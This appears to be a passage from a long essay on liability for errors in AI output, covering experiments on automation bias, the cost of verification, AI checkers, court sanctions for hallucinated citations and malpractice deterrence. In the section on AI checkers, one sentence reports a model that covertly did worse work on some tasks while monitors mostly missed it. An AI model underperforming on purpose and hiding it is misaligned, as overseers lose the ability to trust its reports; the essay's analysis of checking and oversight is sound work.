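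The experiment accompanying this model tested bonuses. The researchers gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs, with an AI's suggestion beside each one. A third earned a fixed amount per correct answer. Another third earned less per correct answer, plus a bonus for each photograph they chose to classify on their own and got right. The rest could earn a larger bonus, but only on photographs where the AI's confidence was low.

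| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the AI's suggestion outright | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve it, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |

The general bonus changed behaviour greatly but slightly reduced accuracy. Some of the matching answers in the last row must reflect honest agreement, but participants said they took the "solve" option to collect the money when they already agreed with the AI. A court that requires a signature on every summary could easily get the same result. The targeted bonus did better because it directed effort to the photographs where people had something to add. The clinic could copy this only if its tool reliably flagged uncertain cases.

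Penalties can also make people trust AI too little. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians gave up a right answer because of the AI's advice 17 times, but kept a wrong answer 61 times when the AI had the right one. A penalty that increased their scepticism of right and wrong advice equally would probably have done more harm than good. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians with conventional resources. More recently, *AI Consilium* cites 2026 reviews in which clinicians with AI outperform those without it on several diagnostic measures, though results vary widely.

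The case for liability looks stronger if damages change behaviour more than small bonuses do. They might, because a threatened loss of $100,000 is far larger than a loss of 10 cents, and an organisation can respond by redesigning its work, which a participant in an experiment cannot. But the experiments made errors unrealistically common. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's studies was wrong about half the time, while the clinic's staff would read 1,000 summaries for every harmful error. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that explained automation bias by where people direct their attention. People find it hard to stay attentive when errors are very rare, so m may well be lower in practice than in the laboratory.

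### Checking a day's work

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Participants in the experiments above did not review output of that kind, but there are good reasons to expect k to rise. The reviewer has more to read, and a mistaken assumption made early can affect everything that follows. The finished product may also not show what the agent looked at and what it ignored, so the reviewer has to reconstruct this.

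A higher checking cost matters less if the work is worth more. Under the checking rule, damages can make a user check the output rather than drop the tool only if m, the share of harmful errors the check finds, is larger than the cost of the check divided by the value of the tool. If the tool saves $30 on a short record, a $6 check has to find more than 20 per cent of harmful errors, and the thorough $23 review has to find more than 77 per cent. If an agent saves a day's work worth $960, a two-hour review costing $240 has to find more than 25 per cent.

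Longer tasks therefore weaken liability only if checking time grows faster than the time saved, or if detection gets worse. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that verification will fall behind. In the simple version of their model, the cost of automating a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power, so it falls towards zero as computing power grows. The cost of verifying the result is

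w × t / S,

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. The time t is milliseconds for an error that stops a program compiling and years for a venture capital investment. Computing power does not appear in this formula. As it grows, more and more tasks become cheap to automate while remaining too expensive to verify, and Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms into automating them anyway.

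Catalini and colleagues assume these cost curves rather than estimating them from data. They also multiply the wage by the whole waiting time, which looks odd because nobody pays an expert to sit and wait for an investment to mature. They justify this by saying that the expert remains responsible for the outcome throughout. Some long tasks are also easy to verify, and they give the examples of protein structures and mathematical proofs, where people can confirm an answer without understanding how the machine found it. Lawyers can similarly confirm that a cited case exists, but they can't so easily tell whether a brief has missed the best argument.

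Their most worrying point concerns S. People gain experience by doing routine work, so if AI takes it over, fewer people will learn enough to check the AI's output. People who already have the skills can also lose them. Bauer (2026) cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues in *Insuring the Fallback* in which experienced endoscopists became worse at detecting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, after routine exposure to AI. A clinic that uses its tool for everything today may therefore have a lower m in five years. It has some reason to prevent this if it will pay for the errors, but less if staff move on and other employers bear the loss.

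### Users who bear only part of the cost

Catalini and colleagues also sketch why users check too little even when checking works. Each user chooses how much to spend on verification, and each further step costs more or achieves less than the one before. Let ϑ (theta) be the fraction of the social harm that the user has to bear. The user keeps spending until

cost of the next step = ϑ × harm that the step prevents.

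Society would want ϑ to equal 1. If it is lower, the user stops too soon, and if it approaches zero, verification disappears.

Suppose the clinic can buy checking in four blocks, each costing $60,000 a year. The first prevents $500,000 of harm, the second $200,000, the third $80,000 and the fourth $30,000. The first three are worth buying, and a clinic that pays for all the harm buys them. A clinic that pays for half the harm buys only two, because the third block saves it just $40,000. A clinic that pays for a tenth saves at most $50,000 on any block, so it buys none and fails to prevent $780,000 of harm that was worth preventing.

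Catalini and colleagues conclude that governments should raise ϑ through strict liability, compulsory insurance and requirements to keep audit trails. This would work well for the clinic with four useful blocks. But where checking doesn't catch errors, raising ϑ would affect only how much the user relies on the tool.

In their account, even full liability for their own errors would not reward users for the benefit their verification methods bring to others. A user who develops a good way to verify AI output creates tools and knowledge that other users can copy, and captures only a small part of the benefit. For example, a clinic that worked out how to catch 80 per cent of errors in medication summaries would protect its own patients, but it would have no financial reason to share the method with other clinics.

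### Getting another AI to do the checking

If human time is the bottleneck, a second AI could do the checking, and Jain and colleagues' results support this approach. Their AI fact-checker, built on one of Google's Gemini models, correctly judged 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot. Individual human workers correctly judged 75.1 per cent, and a majority vote of several workers was correct for 80.6 per cent. These workers were not specialists, but the models were also much weaker than current ones.

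The best results came from combining the workers' judgments with the AI's. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 61 per cent of the time, while the workers' majority vote was right 71 per cent of the time. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, and also giving them search results and quotations raised it to 91.3 per cent. This worked because people and the AI tended to make mistakes on different sentences.

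An AI checker could also lower the damages needed to make checking worthwhile. Suppose one costs the clinic 10 cents per summary and flags 5 per cent of summaries, including half of those with harmful errors. Staff then give each flagged summary the $23 review, which finds 80 per cent of the errors in those summaries. Together, these steps cost an average of $1.25 per summary and catch 40 per cent of all harmful errors. The system pays for itself once damages exceed about $3,100 per error, compared with $120,000 for a $6 human check that catches 5 per cent. At $100,000 of harm per error, it would prevent $400,000 of harm a year for $12,500, and a court that knew these figures could easily find that due care requires it.

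This depends heavily on the checker finding errors that the first model made. If two checks fail independently, with detection rates m₁ and m₂, together they catch 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) of the errors. Two independent checks that each find 80 per cent would together catch 96 per cent. If both miss the same errors, the total stays at 80 per cent. Catalini and colleagues expect models to share blind spots because they have similar designs and training, and warn that using AI to verify AI will make output look safer than it is. However, they assume the size of this effect in their model.

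Marcoccia and colleagues provide limited evidence both for and against using a second model to catch the first one's errors. The model in their experiments got almost all the film questions wrong. They also tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were often right, so a stronger model could have caught many of the errors. But all three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, even though three companies had trained them separately. This is probably because hardly anyone has written the answer down. Medical records create the same problem. If nobody recorded that a patient stopped taking a drug, every model that reads the record may list it as current, whereas a nurse can find out by phoning the patient.

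People who check AI output may also encounter work that is poor for reasons other than honest error. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly failed to detect this.

The clinic's main difficulty is that it cannot observe the checker's detection rate either. A week without flags looks the same whether the summaries were accurate or the checker missed every error. The clinic can estimate the rate by planting errors, as the trial with AI-trained physicians did. If it inserts 100 known mistakes into old summaries and the checker flags 50, then m is probably between 40 and 60 per cent for mistakes of that kind. This takes much less work than reviewing 3,000 summaries to estimate the tool's error rate. But people can plant only the mistakes they think of, and these may not include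 the errors that a model and its checker share.

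## Evidence from sanctioned lawyers and from doctors exposed to malpractice suits

Penalties should work better on lawyers who use AI than on the clinic. A language model drafting a legal brief sometimes invents a court decision, with judges and quotations, and the lawyer, who is the user, may cite it without looking it up. The third parties are the client, who may lose a good argument, and the opponent, who pays for the hours spent searching for cases that do not exist. A lawyer can catch almost any invented case by looking up the citation, which takes about a minute. Opponents have a strong incentive to look for mistakes, judges often look too, and most lawyers can afford a fine of a few thousand dollars.

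The duty to check is also clear. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers who sign a filing in a US federal trial court certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their statements have support in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. Judges can punish violations with *sanctions*, such as fines, reprimands and removal from the case. If penalties do not get users to check their work under these conditions, they are unlikely to get users to check medication summaries.

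### From a $5,000 fine to removal from the case

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, which appears in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim, and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge falsely named as the author of an opinion.

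According to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a list compiled by a company that sells legal data, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether one of the invented cases was real, and it replied that it was. Castel based the penalty on bad faith, including the lawyers' misleading statements after the problem came to light. Other lawyers therefore could not tell from *Mata* what penalty they would face for an honest failure to check.

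Two years later, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner suing Alabama's former prisons commissioner accused the commissioner's lawyers of inventing citations. A partner at their large firm, Butler Snow, had used ChatGPT without verifying the results. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Court Turns Up the Heat on Attorneys Using ChatGPT for Research* quotes Judge Anna Manasco as writing that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case, referred them to the state bar and made them send her order to the clients, opponents and judges in all their pending cases, but she did not fine them. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers off case* reports that she spared the firm because it had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct. Butler Snow had policies on AI and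 had warned its lawyers repeatedly, so the case also shows that a careful organisation can still fail to get an individual to spend a few minutes checking.

The fines had grown by March 2026. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee fined two lawyers $15,000 each after they filed briefs containing more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. It also ordered them to pay their opponents' full legal fees for the appeal and double costs. Judge John Bush wrote in the court's opinion that smaller fines "have plainly been inadequate". The lawyers refused to say whether they had used AI, and the court did not decide whether they had. A lower federal court had already suspended one of them for five years for lying to it, so they may not be typical of lawyers who just trust a chatbot too much.

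In July 2025, in *Coomer v. Lindell*, a federal court in Colorado fined two lawyers for Mike Lindell, the chief executive of MyPillow, over a filing with nearly thirty defective citations. The lead lawyer and the lawyer's firm had to pay $3,000, and the second lawyer another $3,000. In May 2026 the court fined the lead lawyer and the firm a further $5,000 because a later brief had described a trial court's decision as a ruling of the appeals court above it. The judge noted the earlier sanction for "this exact type of error". The first fine evidently did not make the lawyer check everything, but it may have had some effect, since one mislabelled decision is a lot better than nearly thirty defective citations.

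Few lawyers have appeared in these cases more than once. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 US cases from Charlotin's database and found five lawyers involved in more than one, who together accounted for 12 cases. Most of the cases were recent, however, so the lawyers had had little time to reoffend. Ninety per cent of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were solo practices, where there is no colleague to check a brief. Large firms make these mistakes too. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* notes that Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, apologised to a judge in 2026 for a filing full of AI errors.

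### Have the sanctions failed?

*Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) argues that sanctions have not stopped lawyers from citing invented authorities. Rodriguez collected 50 federal cases in which judges considered Rule 11 sanctions for such citations. Individual fines ranged from $250 to $7,500, and new cases kept arriving. Several judges have drawn the same conclusion from the same trend. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

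Vaquill (2026) analysed an October 2026 copy of Charlotin's data, which had 2,184 decisions worldwide, including 1,492 in the United States. US decisions involving lawyers had risen steeply, from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October.

But these counts would probably have risen even if the sanctions worked, because lawyers' use of AI has grown quickly. By 2025, more than half of lawyers at private US firms were using generative AI for at least one work task, according to a survey that Rodriguez cites. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-drafted briefs one year and 100,000 the next, while fear of sanctions cuts the share with invented cases from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The number of briefs with invented cases still rises from 200 to 1,000.

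Courts and opponents have also become better at finding invented cases. Charlotin started the database only in April 2025, so its count of 14 cases for 2024 may be low partly because few people were looking. When a lawyer looks up a citation, finds nothing and deletes it, the error leaves no record.

Decisions also come long after the filings. In *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission*, one of the cases on Vaquill's list, opposing counsel pointed out the invented citations in April 2025, but the court did not impose its $10,000 penalty until March 2026. The case counts towards the 2026 total, even though the lawyer filed the brief before *Johnson v. Dunn* and the heavier penalties that followed.

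More recent counts show a decline. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth as of late November, when the worldwide total was 2,334. Rodriguez's data end in 2025, before this decline.

The fall in new cases does not show that sanctions work, either. Charlotin attributes it mostly to better models and tools. Some of the fall may also disappear as older decisions are added to the database. Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put the total at 712 around December 2025, but subtracting the four quarterly figures from the latest total leaves about 940 cases from before 2026. New cases in the last weeks of December probably explain only part of that gap, and late additions the rest.

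A better test would measure how often invented citations appear in filings, including those nobody challenged. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. Yin conservatively estimated that 146,932 references were invented in 2025 alone, and found that journals and preprint sites had caught only a fraction of them. Rodriguez's central claim remains unproven until someone audits court filings in a similar way and compares error rates before and after a court raised its penalties.

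### Why the penalties may still be too weak

Rodriguez is more persuasive about how the sanctions work. Deterrence theory holds that punishment deters best when it is certain, severe and quick, and Rodriguez finds problems with the sanctions in all three respects.

Sanctions are less certain because judges disagree about whether carelessness is enough to justify them. In federal courts in New York, a judge who considers Rule 11 sanctions without a request from the other side must find bad faith. In *United States v. Cohen*, a lawyer representing Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, cited three invented cases that Cohen had supplied, believing that a respected colleague had found them. The judge saw at most "extreme carelessness" and imposed no sanction. A bad-faith rule gives lawyers a reason not to lie but little reason to check their citations. Rodriguez proposes that every court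 ask whether the lawyer acted reasonably, a test much closer to the negligence rule in the accident model.

The severity of a sanction need not match the harm, because Rule 11 limits it to what is enough to deter repetition and fines usually go to the court. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, the other side spent $23,495.90 dealing with false citations in 11 filings, and in *ByoPlanet International v. Johansson* the other side spent $85,567.75. The judges in those cases made the offending side pay, but Rodriguez found that courts rarely do so, partly because Rule 11 provides for fee awards only when a party has successfully asked for sanctions. Rodriguez's most useful proposal is probably to let judges award fees in proceedings they start themselves, which would bring the penalty closer to the harm.

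Delay is partly due to a "safe harbour" rule, under which a party that wants sanctions must first give its opponent 21 days to withdraw the filing. An opponent who withdraws it avoids sanctions. Rodriguez would abolish this protection for filings that cite invented authorities. This might have less effect than expected, because judges started most of the known proceedings themselves, and the safe harbour does not apply to those. But the known proceedings would not include cases that ended in a quiet withdrawal.

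By a rough estimate, fines alone may not make even an easy check worthwhile. Suppose a brief has 20 citations and looking them up takes 20 minutes, or $100 of the lawyer's time. If one unchecked AI draft in ten contains an invented case, checking saves the lawyer money only if the expected penalty for filing such a draft exceeds $1,000. Of the 587 US decisions involving lawyers that Vaquill counted, 158 included a fine or fee award, with a median of $3,000. If courts catch half of the bad briefs, the typical expected payment is about $400. A few large awards, up to $110,204, raise the average.

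But the fine is only part of the penalty. In this example, checking becomes worthwhile if the lost clients, bar discipline and embarrassment from appearing in a published decision are worse for the lawyer than losing about $1,200, as they surely are for most lawyers. Those who still skip the check are probably underestimating either how often the tool invents cases or the chance of getting caught. Larger fines may therefore do little to change their behaviour, as with the clinic that believed its error rate was 1 in 100,000. Pfefferkorn notes that many of the lawyers had not understood that AI tools can produce inaccurate results, despite years of headlines.

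### People without lawyers

Most of the US decisions involve people representing themselves rather than lawyers. Vaquill counted 885 such cases, about 60 per cent of the US total. These people have no licence to lose and often little money. Some also lack access to legal databases, which makes AI output harder to check. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York judges were not imposing large fines on them. Self-represented litigants can still face serious penalties. In 2023 a court in Maine dismissed one litigant's complaint over invented material and awarded legal fees against them.

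People without lawyers face weaker penalties than lawyers do, so they provide a rough comparison group. Both groups have gained access to better AI tools and face judges who are more alert to invented cases. If heavier penalties had strongly deterred lawyers, the lawyers' share of cases should have fallen. The US data that Pfefferkorn downloaded in October 2025 contained 114 cases involving lawyers and 160 involving people without them, so the lawyers' share was 42 per cent. A year later the numbers were 587 and 885, a share of 40 per cent. AI use may have grown faster among lawyers, which would hide some deterrence, and many of the later decisions concern old filings. Still, the comparison shows no sign of a large effect.

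### What malpractice suits do to medical care

In medicine, it is much harder to tell whether a doctor took enough care. Patients can die despite careful treatment or recover despite careless treatment, so doctors learn slowly which precautions matter, and courts may never learn. But US states have changed their malpractice rules at different times, which lets researchers compare doctors working under different rules.

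*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello et al., 2020) reviewed 37 studies published between 1990 and 2019. The studies looked for a relationship between the quality of care and the legal pressure on doctors, using measures of pressure such as insurance premiums, the number and size of malpractice payments, and state laws that limit claims.

| Outcome | Studies | No association with liability | Some or limited evidence of one |
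| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Childbirth, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as adverse events and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. This does not show that liability has no effect. Most of the studies compared more legal pressure with less, rather than with none. Insurers pay most malpractice damages, so an individual doctor may hardly notice the difference. The measures are also broad. If negligence caused 5 per cent of hospital deaths and liability prevented a tenth of those, total deaths would fall by only 0.5 per cent, which a study could easily miss.

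Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, did find an effect using a more sensitive measure than deaths. They looked at adverse events in hospital that good care can often prevent, such as an object left inside a patient after surgery. They studied five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005, and compared the change in those states with the change over the same years in states that had not adopted caps, a method known as difference-in-differences. Preventable events gradually became more common in the states with caps, relative to the others. The gradual rise is more consistent with hospitals slowly cutting back on safety than with surgeons suddenly becoming careless. But the study covered only five states with new caps, and anything else that changed in them at the time could distort the result.

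Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena (2016) reached a different result on caps in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* Using other hospital records and quality measures, they found no evidence that care got worse when states limited damages. They did find signs that care improved when states changed the negligence standard to demand more of doctors. The strongest example is a state that switches from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by national practice, which raises the standard wherever local practice has fallen behind. Telling doctors more exactly what due care requires may therefore do more than changing how much they pay for falling short. Since the two studies disagree, neither result on caps should be treated as settled.

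### Defensive medicine

Researchers have had more success finding effects on spending. *Defensive medicine* means tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly patients with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. State reforms that directly reduced liability, such as caps on damages, lowered hospital spending by 5 to 9 per cent without substantially affecting deaths or complications.

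Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, came closer to comparing liability with no liability. Active-duty members of the US military cannot sue over negligent treatment in a military hospital, but their families can, and so can anyone treated in a civilian hospital. Patients who choose military hospitals may differ from others, so Frakes and Gruber used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which forced patients elsewhere. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. The true effect of removing liability could be larger, because doctors who treat both active-duty patients and their families may keep the same habits for both.

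Unlike some other studies, *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine, Revisited* (Myungho Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman, 2017) found no savings from damage caps. In nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005, Medicare's hospital spending did not change significantly, and its spending on doctors' services rose by about 4 per cent. The paper also re-examined the caps of the 1980s and found no drop in spending. Defensive medicine probably exists, but a state cannot count on damage caps to reduce it.

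### Errors that are expensive to check

Invented court cases are among the AI errors that user liability should deter best, yet some lawyers still file them. Other legal errors are harder to catch. In *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 case on Vaquill's list, every case the lawyer cited was real, but the briefs contained three invented quotations and misstated what two decisions had held. Looking up the case names would not have revealed these errors. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California lawyer used several AI programs to check a brief for errors, but 21 of its 23 quotations from cases were fabricated.

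To catch a subtly misstated ruling, a lawyer has to read the case. If that takes 15 minutes for each of 20 citations, checking the brief costs $1,500 instead of $100. If one draft in ten is bad, checking is worth the cost only when the expected penalty for filing a bad draft exceeds $15,000, which is about what each lawyer in *Whiting* paid in fines for more than two dozen bad citations. Courts could raise penalties that far, but they would also have to notice the errors, and an opponent needs much longer to spot a subtly misstated ruling than a missing case. As better models stop inventing cases, misstated rulings will probably make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

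The medical studies suggest that heavier liability would have a modest effect on a clinic's safety and a more visible effect on what its staff do to protect themselves. A worried manager might require two signatures on each summary, order repeat tests or stop using the tool. Stopping would help patients if the tool did more harm than good, as with the short records. A second signature would probably achieve little, because the second person would be no better than the first at spotting a plausible mistake.

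Malpractice claims have sometimes helped reveal hidden errors. John Tinker and colleagues (1989), in *Role of Monitoring Devices in Prevention of Anesthetic Mishaps*, had anaesthetists review more than 1,000 closed claims from 17 insurers. With hindsight, the reviewers judged that better monitoring could have prevented almost a third of the bad outcomes. Most of the benefit would have come from using two devices together, which measure oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath. No single hospital would have seen enough of these accidents to notice the pattern. Insurers could do something similar for AI summaries by pooling claims from thousands of clinics, but only if someone had first connected each patient's injury to the tool.

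## Harms that are never traced and users who cannot pay

Lawyers who cite invented cases often get caught, and most can afford the fine. But the clinic's patients may never discover that a summary was wrong, and if they do, a small practice may not have enough money to compensate them.

Both possibilities reduce what the clinic expects to pay. Let s be the chance that a harmful error leads to payment, D the damages a court would award, and W the clinic's assets, which are the most it can lose. Its expected liability for each harmful error is then roughly

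s × min(D, W),

where min(D, W) is the smaller of the two amounts. With damages of $100,000, assets of $400,000 and one chance in five of having to pay, this comes to $20,000. If the clinic had only $50,000, it would come to $10,000. The formula is rough because the same assets have to cover every error the clinic makes in a year.

### Errors that nobody traces

If a fifth of harms lead to payment, the clinic expects to pay $200,000 a year for causing $1 million of harm. A $60,000 check that finds 20 per cent of the errors would prevent $200,000 of harm but save the clinic only $40,000 in payments, so the clinic does not check. Checking would save the clinic money only if it found more than 30 per cent of errors, compared with 6 per cent if every harm led to payment.

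The clinic also has less reason to limit its use of the tool. Its expected damages fall from $100 to $20 per summary, which is less than the $30 of staff time that a draft saves on a short record. So it goes back to using the tool for all 8,000 short records, which saves $240,000 in staff time and causes $800,000 of harm.

The true share may be lower than one in five. In *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) linked reviews of more than 30,000 hospital records from New York with the state's malpractice claims. They estimated that negligence had injured 27,179 patients statewide and that patients had filed 3,570 claims, or one for every 7.6 negligent injuries. But most of the claims in their sample concerned events that did not meet their definition of a negligent injury, and only 1.53 per cent of negligent injuries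 led to a claim. At that rate the clinic would expect to pay at most about $15,000 a year, so even a perfect check would not be worth $60,000 to it.

Malpractice claims by patients who suffered no negligent injury also weaken deterrence. Liability encourages doctors to take care only to the extent that care lowers what they expect to pay, and care lowers that amount less if patients also sue careful doctors.

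These records date from 1984, and electronic records have probably made some errors easier to trace since then. A patient can also sue over a wrong dose without knowing that AI was involved, but the patient still has to suspect that the dose, rather than the illness, caused the harm. If the clinic settles the claim without finding out where the wrong dose came from, it learns nothing about the tool from the settlement.

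The calculation for the clinic assumes that the traced harms are a random fifth of the total, which may be wrong. Suppose instead that two of the ten errors are obvious to anyone who compares the summary with the record, and the other eight are subtle. A quick check would catch the two obvious errors, which are also the only ones a patient's lawyer would find. The check would then remove all of the clinic's liability and be well worth $60,000. The subtle errors would still cost patients $800,000 a year, but they would cost the clinic nothing, so it would have no reason to look for a better check or use the tool less.

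Sometimes a patient has clearly got worse and only the cause is in doubt. Suppose nobody can distinguish ten patients harmed by bad summaries from 40 others whose illness got worse on its own. For each of the 50, the chance that a summary caused the harm is 20 per cent. That is below the courts' usual 50 per cent threshold, so the clinic pays nobody.

Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* describes an alternative that courts have sometimes used, *proportional liability*, in which a defendant pays each victim a share of the loss equal to the probability of having caused it. The clinic would pay each of the 50 patients $20,000, which brings its total liability back to the full $1 million. If it halved its errors, 45 patients would get worse, and the probability that it had caused any one patient's loss would fall to 11 per cent. The clinic would then pay $500,000, so its savings would equal the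 harm it prevented.

A court needs the clinic's own error rate to work out that probability, but that rate may be unknown. If the court instead applied a standard 20 per cent to every clinic, this clinic would save only $100,000 by halving its errors.

### Multiplying the damages

The classic remedy when injurers escape paying for some harms is to raise the damages for the others. If a share s of harms leads to payment, damages of H/s make expected liability equal to the harm H, since s × H/s = H. In an example from Shavell, an injurer who causes a $10,000 loss should pay $20,000 if victims sue half the time, and $30,000 if they sue a third of the time. The clinic, which pays for one error in five, should pay $500,000 for each one it pays for.

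Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, use this reasoning to decide when courts should award punitive damages, which exceed the harm done. They argue that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award them only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. A firm that dumps toxic waste at night should therefore pay extra, but not one that causes harm in plain view. *Deterrence and Damages* notes that some judges have begun to accept the multiplier as a possible reason for punitive damages.

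For AI errors, the multiplier could become too large for courts to accept. If 1.53 per cent of harms led to payment, the clinic would owe 65 times the harm, or $6.5 million per error. In *State Farm v. Campbell*, the US Supreme Court struck down a punitive award of $145 million in a case where actual damages were $1 million. In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker*, it limited punitive damages in maritime cases to the amount of actual damages. *Punitive Damages by Numbers* argues that this 1:1 limit has no sound scientific basis. The limit allows courts to at most double what an injurer pays, so punitive damages under it can restore full incentives only if at least half of harms lead to payment. Courts also tend to reserve punitive damages for conduct far below the proper standard, so a clinic that missed an error it could not detect would not owe them.

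If nobody ever learns that the tool erred, s is zero and no multiplier helps. A multiplier also does not correct a clinic's mistaken belief that only one summary in 100,000 does harm.

Multiplied damages can also discourage clinics from disclosing mistakes. A clinic that finds an old mistake in its files has much more reason to keep quiet if telling the patient could cost it $500,000 instead of $100,000. Multiplied damages can also lead clinics to spend too much on prevention. If the errors that patients trace are the same two obvious ones that a quick check finds, the clinic would be willing to spend up to $1 million on a check that prevents $200,000 of harm.

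Making errors easier to trace avoids most of these problems. Suppose the clinic had to keep every AI draft alongside the version its staff signed, and this raised the share of harms that led to payment from 20 to 40 per cent. A check that finds 20 per cent of the errors would then save the clinic $80,000 a year, so it would be worth doing. The law would have to require these records, because a clinic has little reason to collect evidence against itself.

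### Users with too little to lose

People and firms are *judgment-proof* if they cannot pay in full for the harm they may cause. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 just like one of $30,000. This can lead people to take too little care and to do risky things too often. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then spends too little on making it safe.

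Suppose the clinic has $400,000, every harm leads to a claim, and a $60,000 check finds half the errors, preventing $500,000 of harm a year. For simplicity, this example treats the expected annual losses as certain. The clinic loses everything whether patients claim $1 million without checks or $500,000 with them, so it does not check. Under strict liability, it has a reason to check only if the check finds more than 66 per cent of errors, because otherwise claims would use up the $340,000 left after paying for the check.

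The incentive is slightly stronger if errors occur at random. A clinic that checks would then have about one chance in four of causing three or fewer harmful errors in a year, few enough that it could stay in business. This makes checking worth about $42,000 a year to the clinic, which is still less than checking costs. That figure is based on Shavell's assumption that care takes effort rather than cash. If the clinic instead paid for checks with money that its patients would otherwise collect, the patients would in effect bear part of the cost, and the clinic might check.

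Negligence gives judgment-proof users a stronger incentive to take care. Under strict liability, care only makes ruinous damages less likely, whereas under negligence due care removes liability altogether. A court would require a $6 check that prevents $50 of expected harm. The clinic would therefore spend $60,000 on checks and owe nothing, rather than skip them and lose $400,000. It would still check if it had only $100,000. Shavell proves that, in general, injurers need fewer assets to take the right level of care under negligence than under strict liability. Patients still bear the $500,000 of harm that the checks miss.

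This advantage disappears if checking finds only 5 per cent of errors, because due care then does not include checking. Strict liability used to help in that case by making the clinic give up the tool for short records, but this also depends on the clinic's assets:

| How the clinic uses the tool | Staff time saved | Harm to patients | Clinic's gain if it can pay in full | Clinic's gain if it has $400,000 |
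| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long records only | $240,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| All records | $480,000 | $1,000,000 | −$520,000 | $80,000 |

With $400,000, the clinic does better by using the tool for everything. This assumes that the owners take the savings out of the business before the claims arrive. Shavell notes that injurers' incentives get worse when they can shield assets this way, for example by moving them to a holding company. Neither liability rule restrains this clinic, which cannot detect the tool's errors or pay for them.

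The damages multiplier also works less well when users have few assets. Suppose again that a fifth of harms lead to claims, and that a check finds half of all errors. If damages are $100,000 per error, the check cuts the clinic's expected payments by about $93,000 a year. If damages rise to $500,000, the check still cuts them by about $93,000, because a single claim would then use up all the clinic's assets.

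Judgment-proof users also have less reason to buy liability insurance. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover at a fair price, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would not otherwise have borne. Shavell shows that even people who dislike risk will buy no cover if their assets are low enough. If a negligence rule worked perfectly, nobody would buy cover, because taking due care would be a cheaper way to avoid liability. In practice, people may still want it in case a court wrongly finds them negligent.

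### What happened when Texas required bonds

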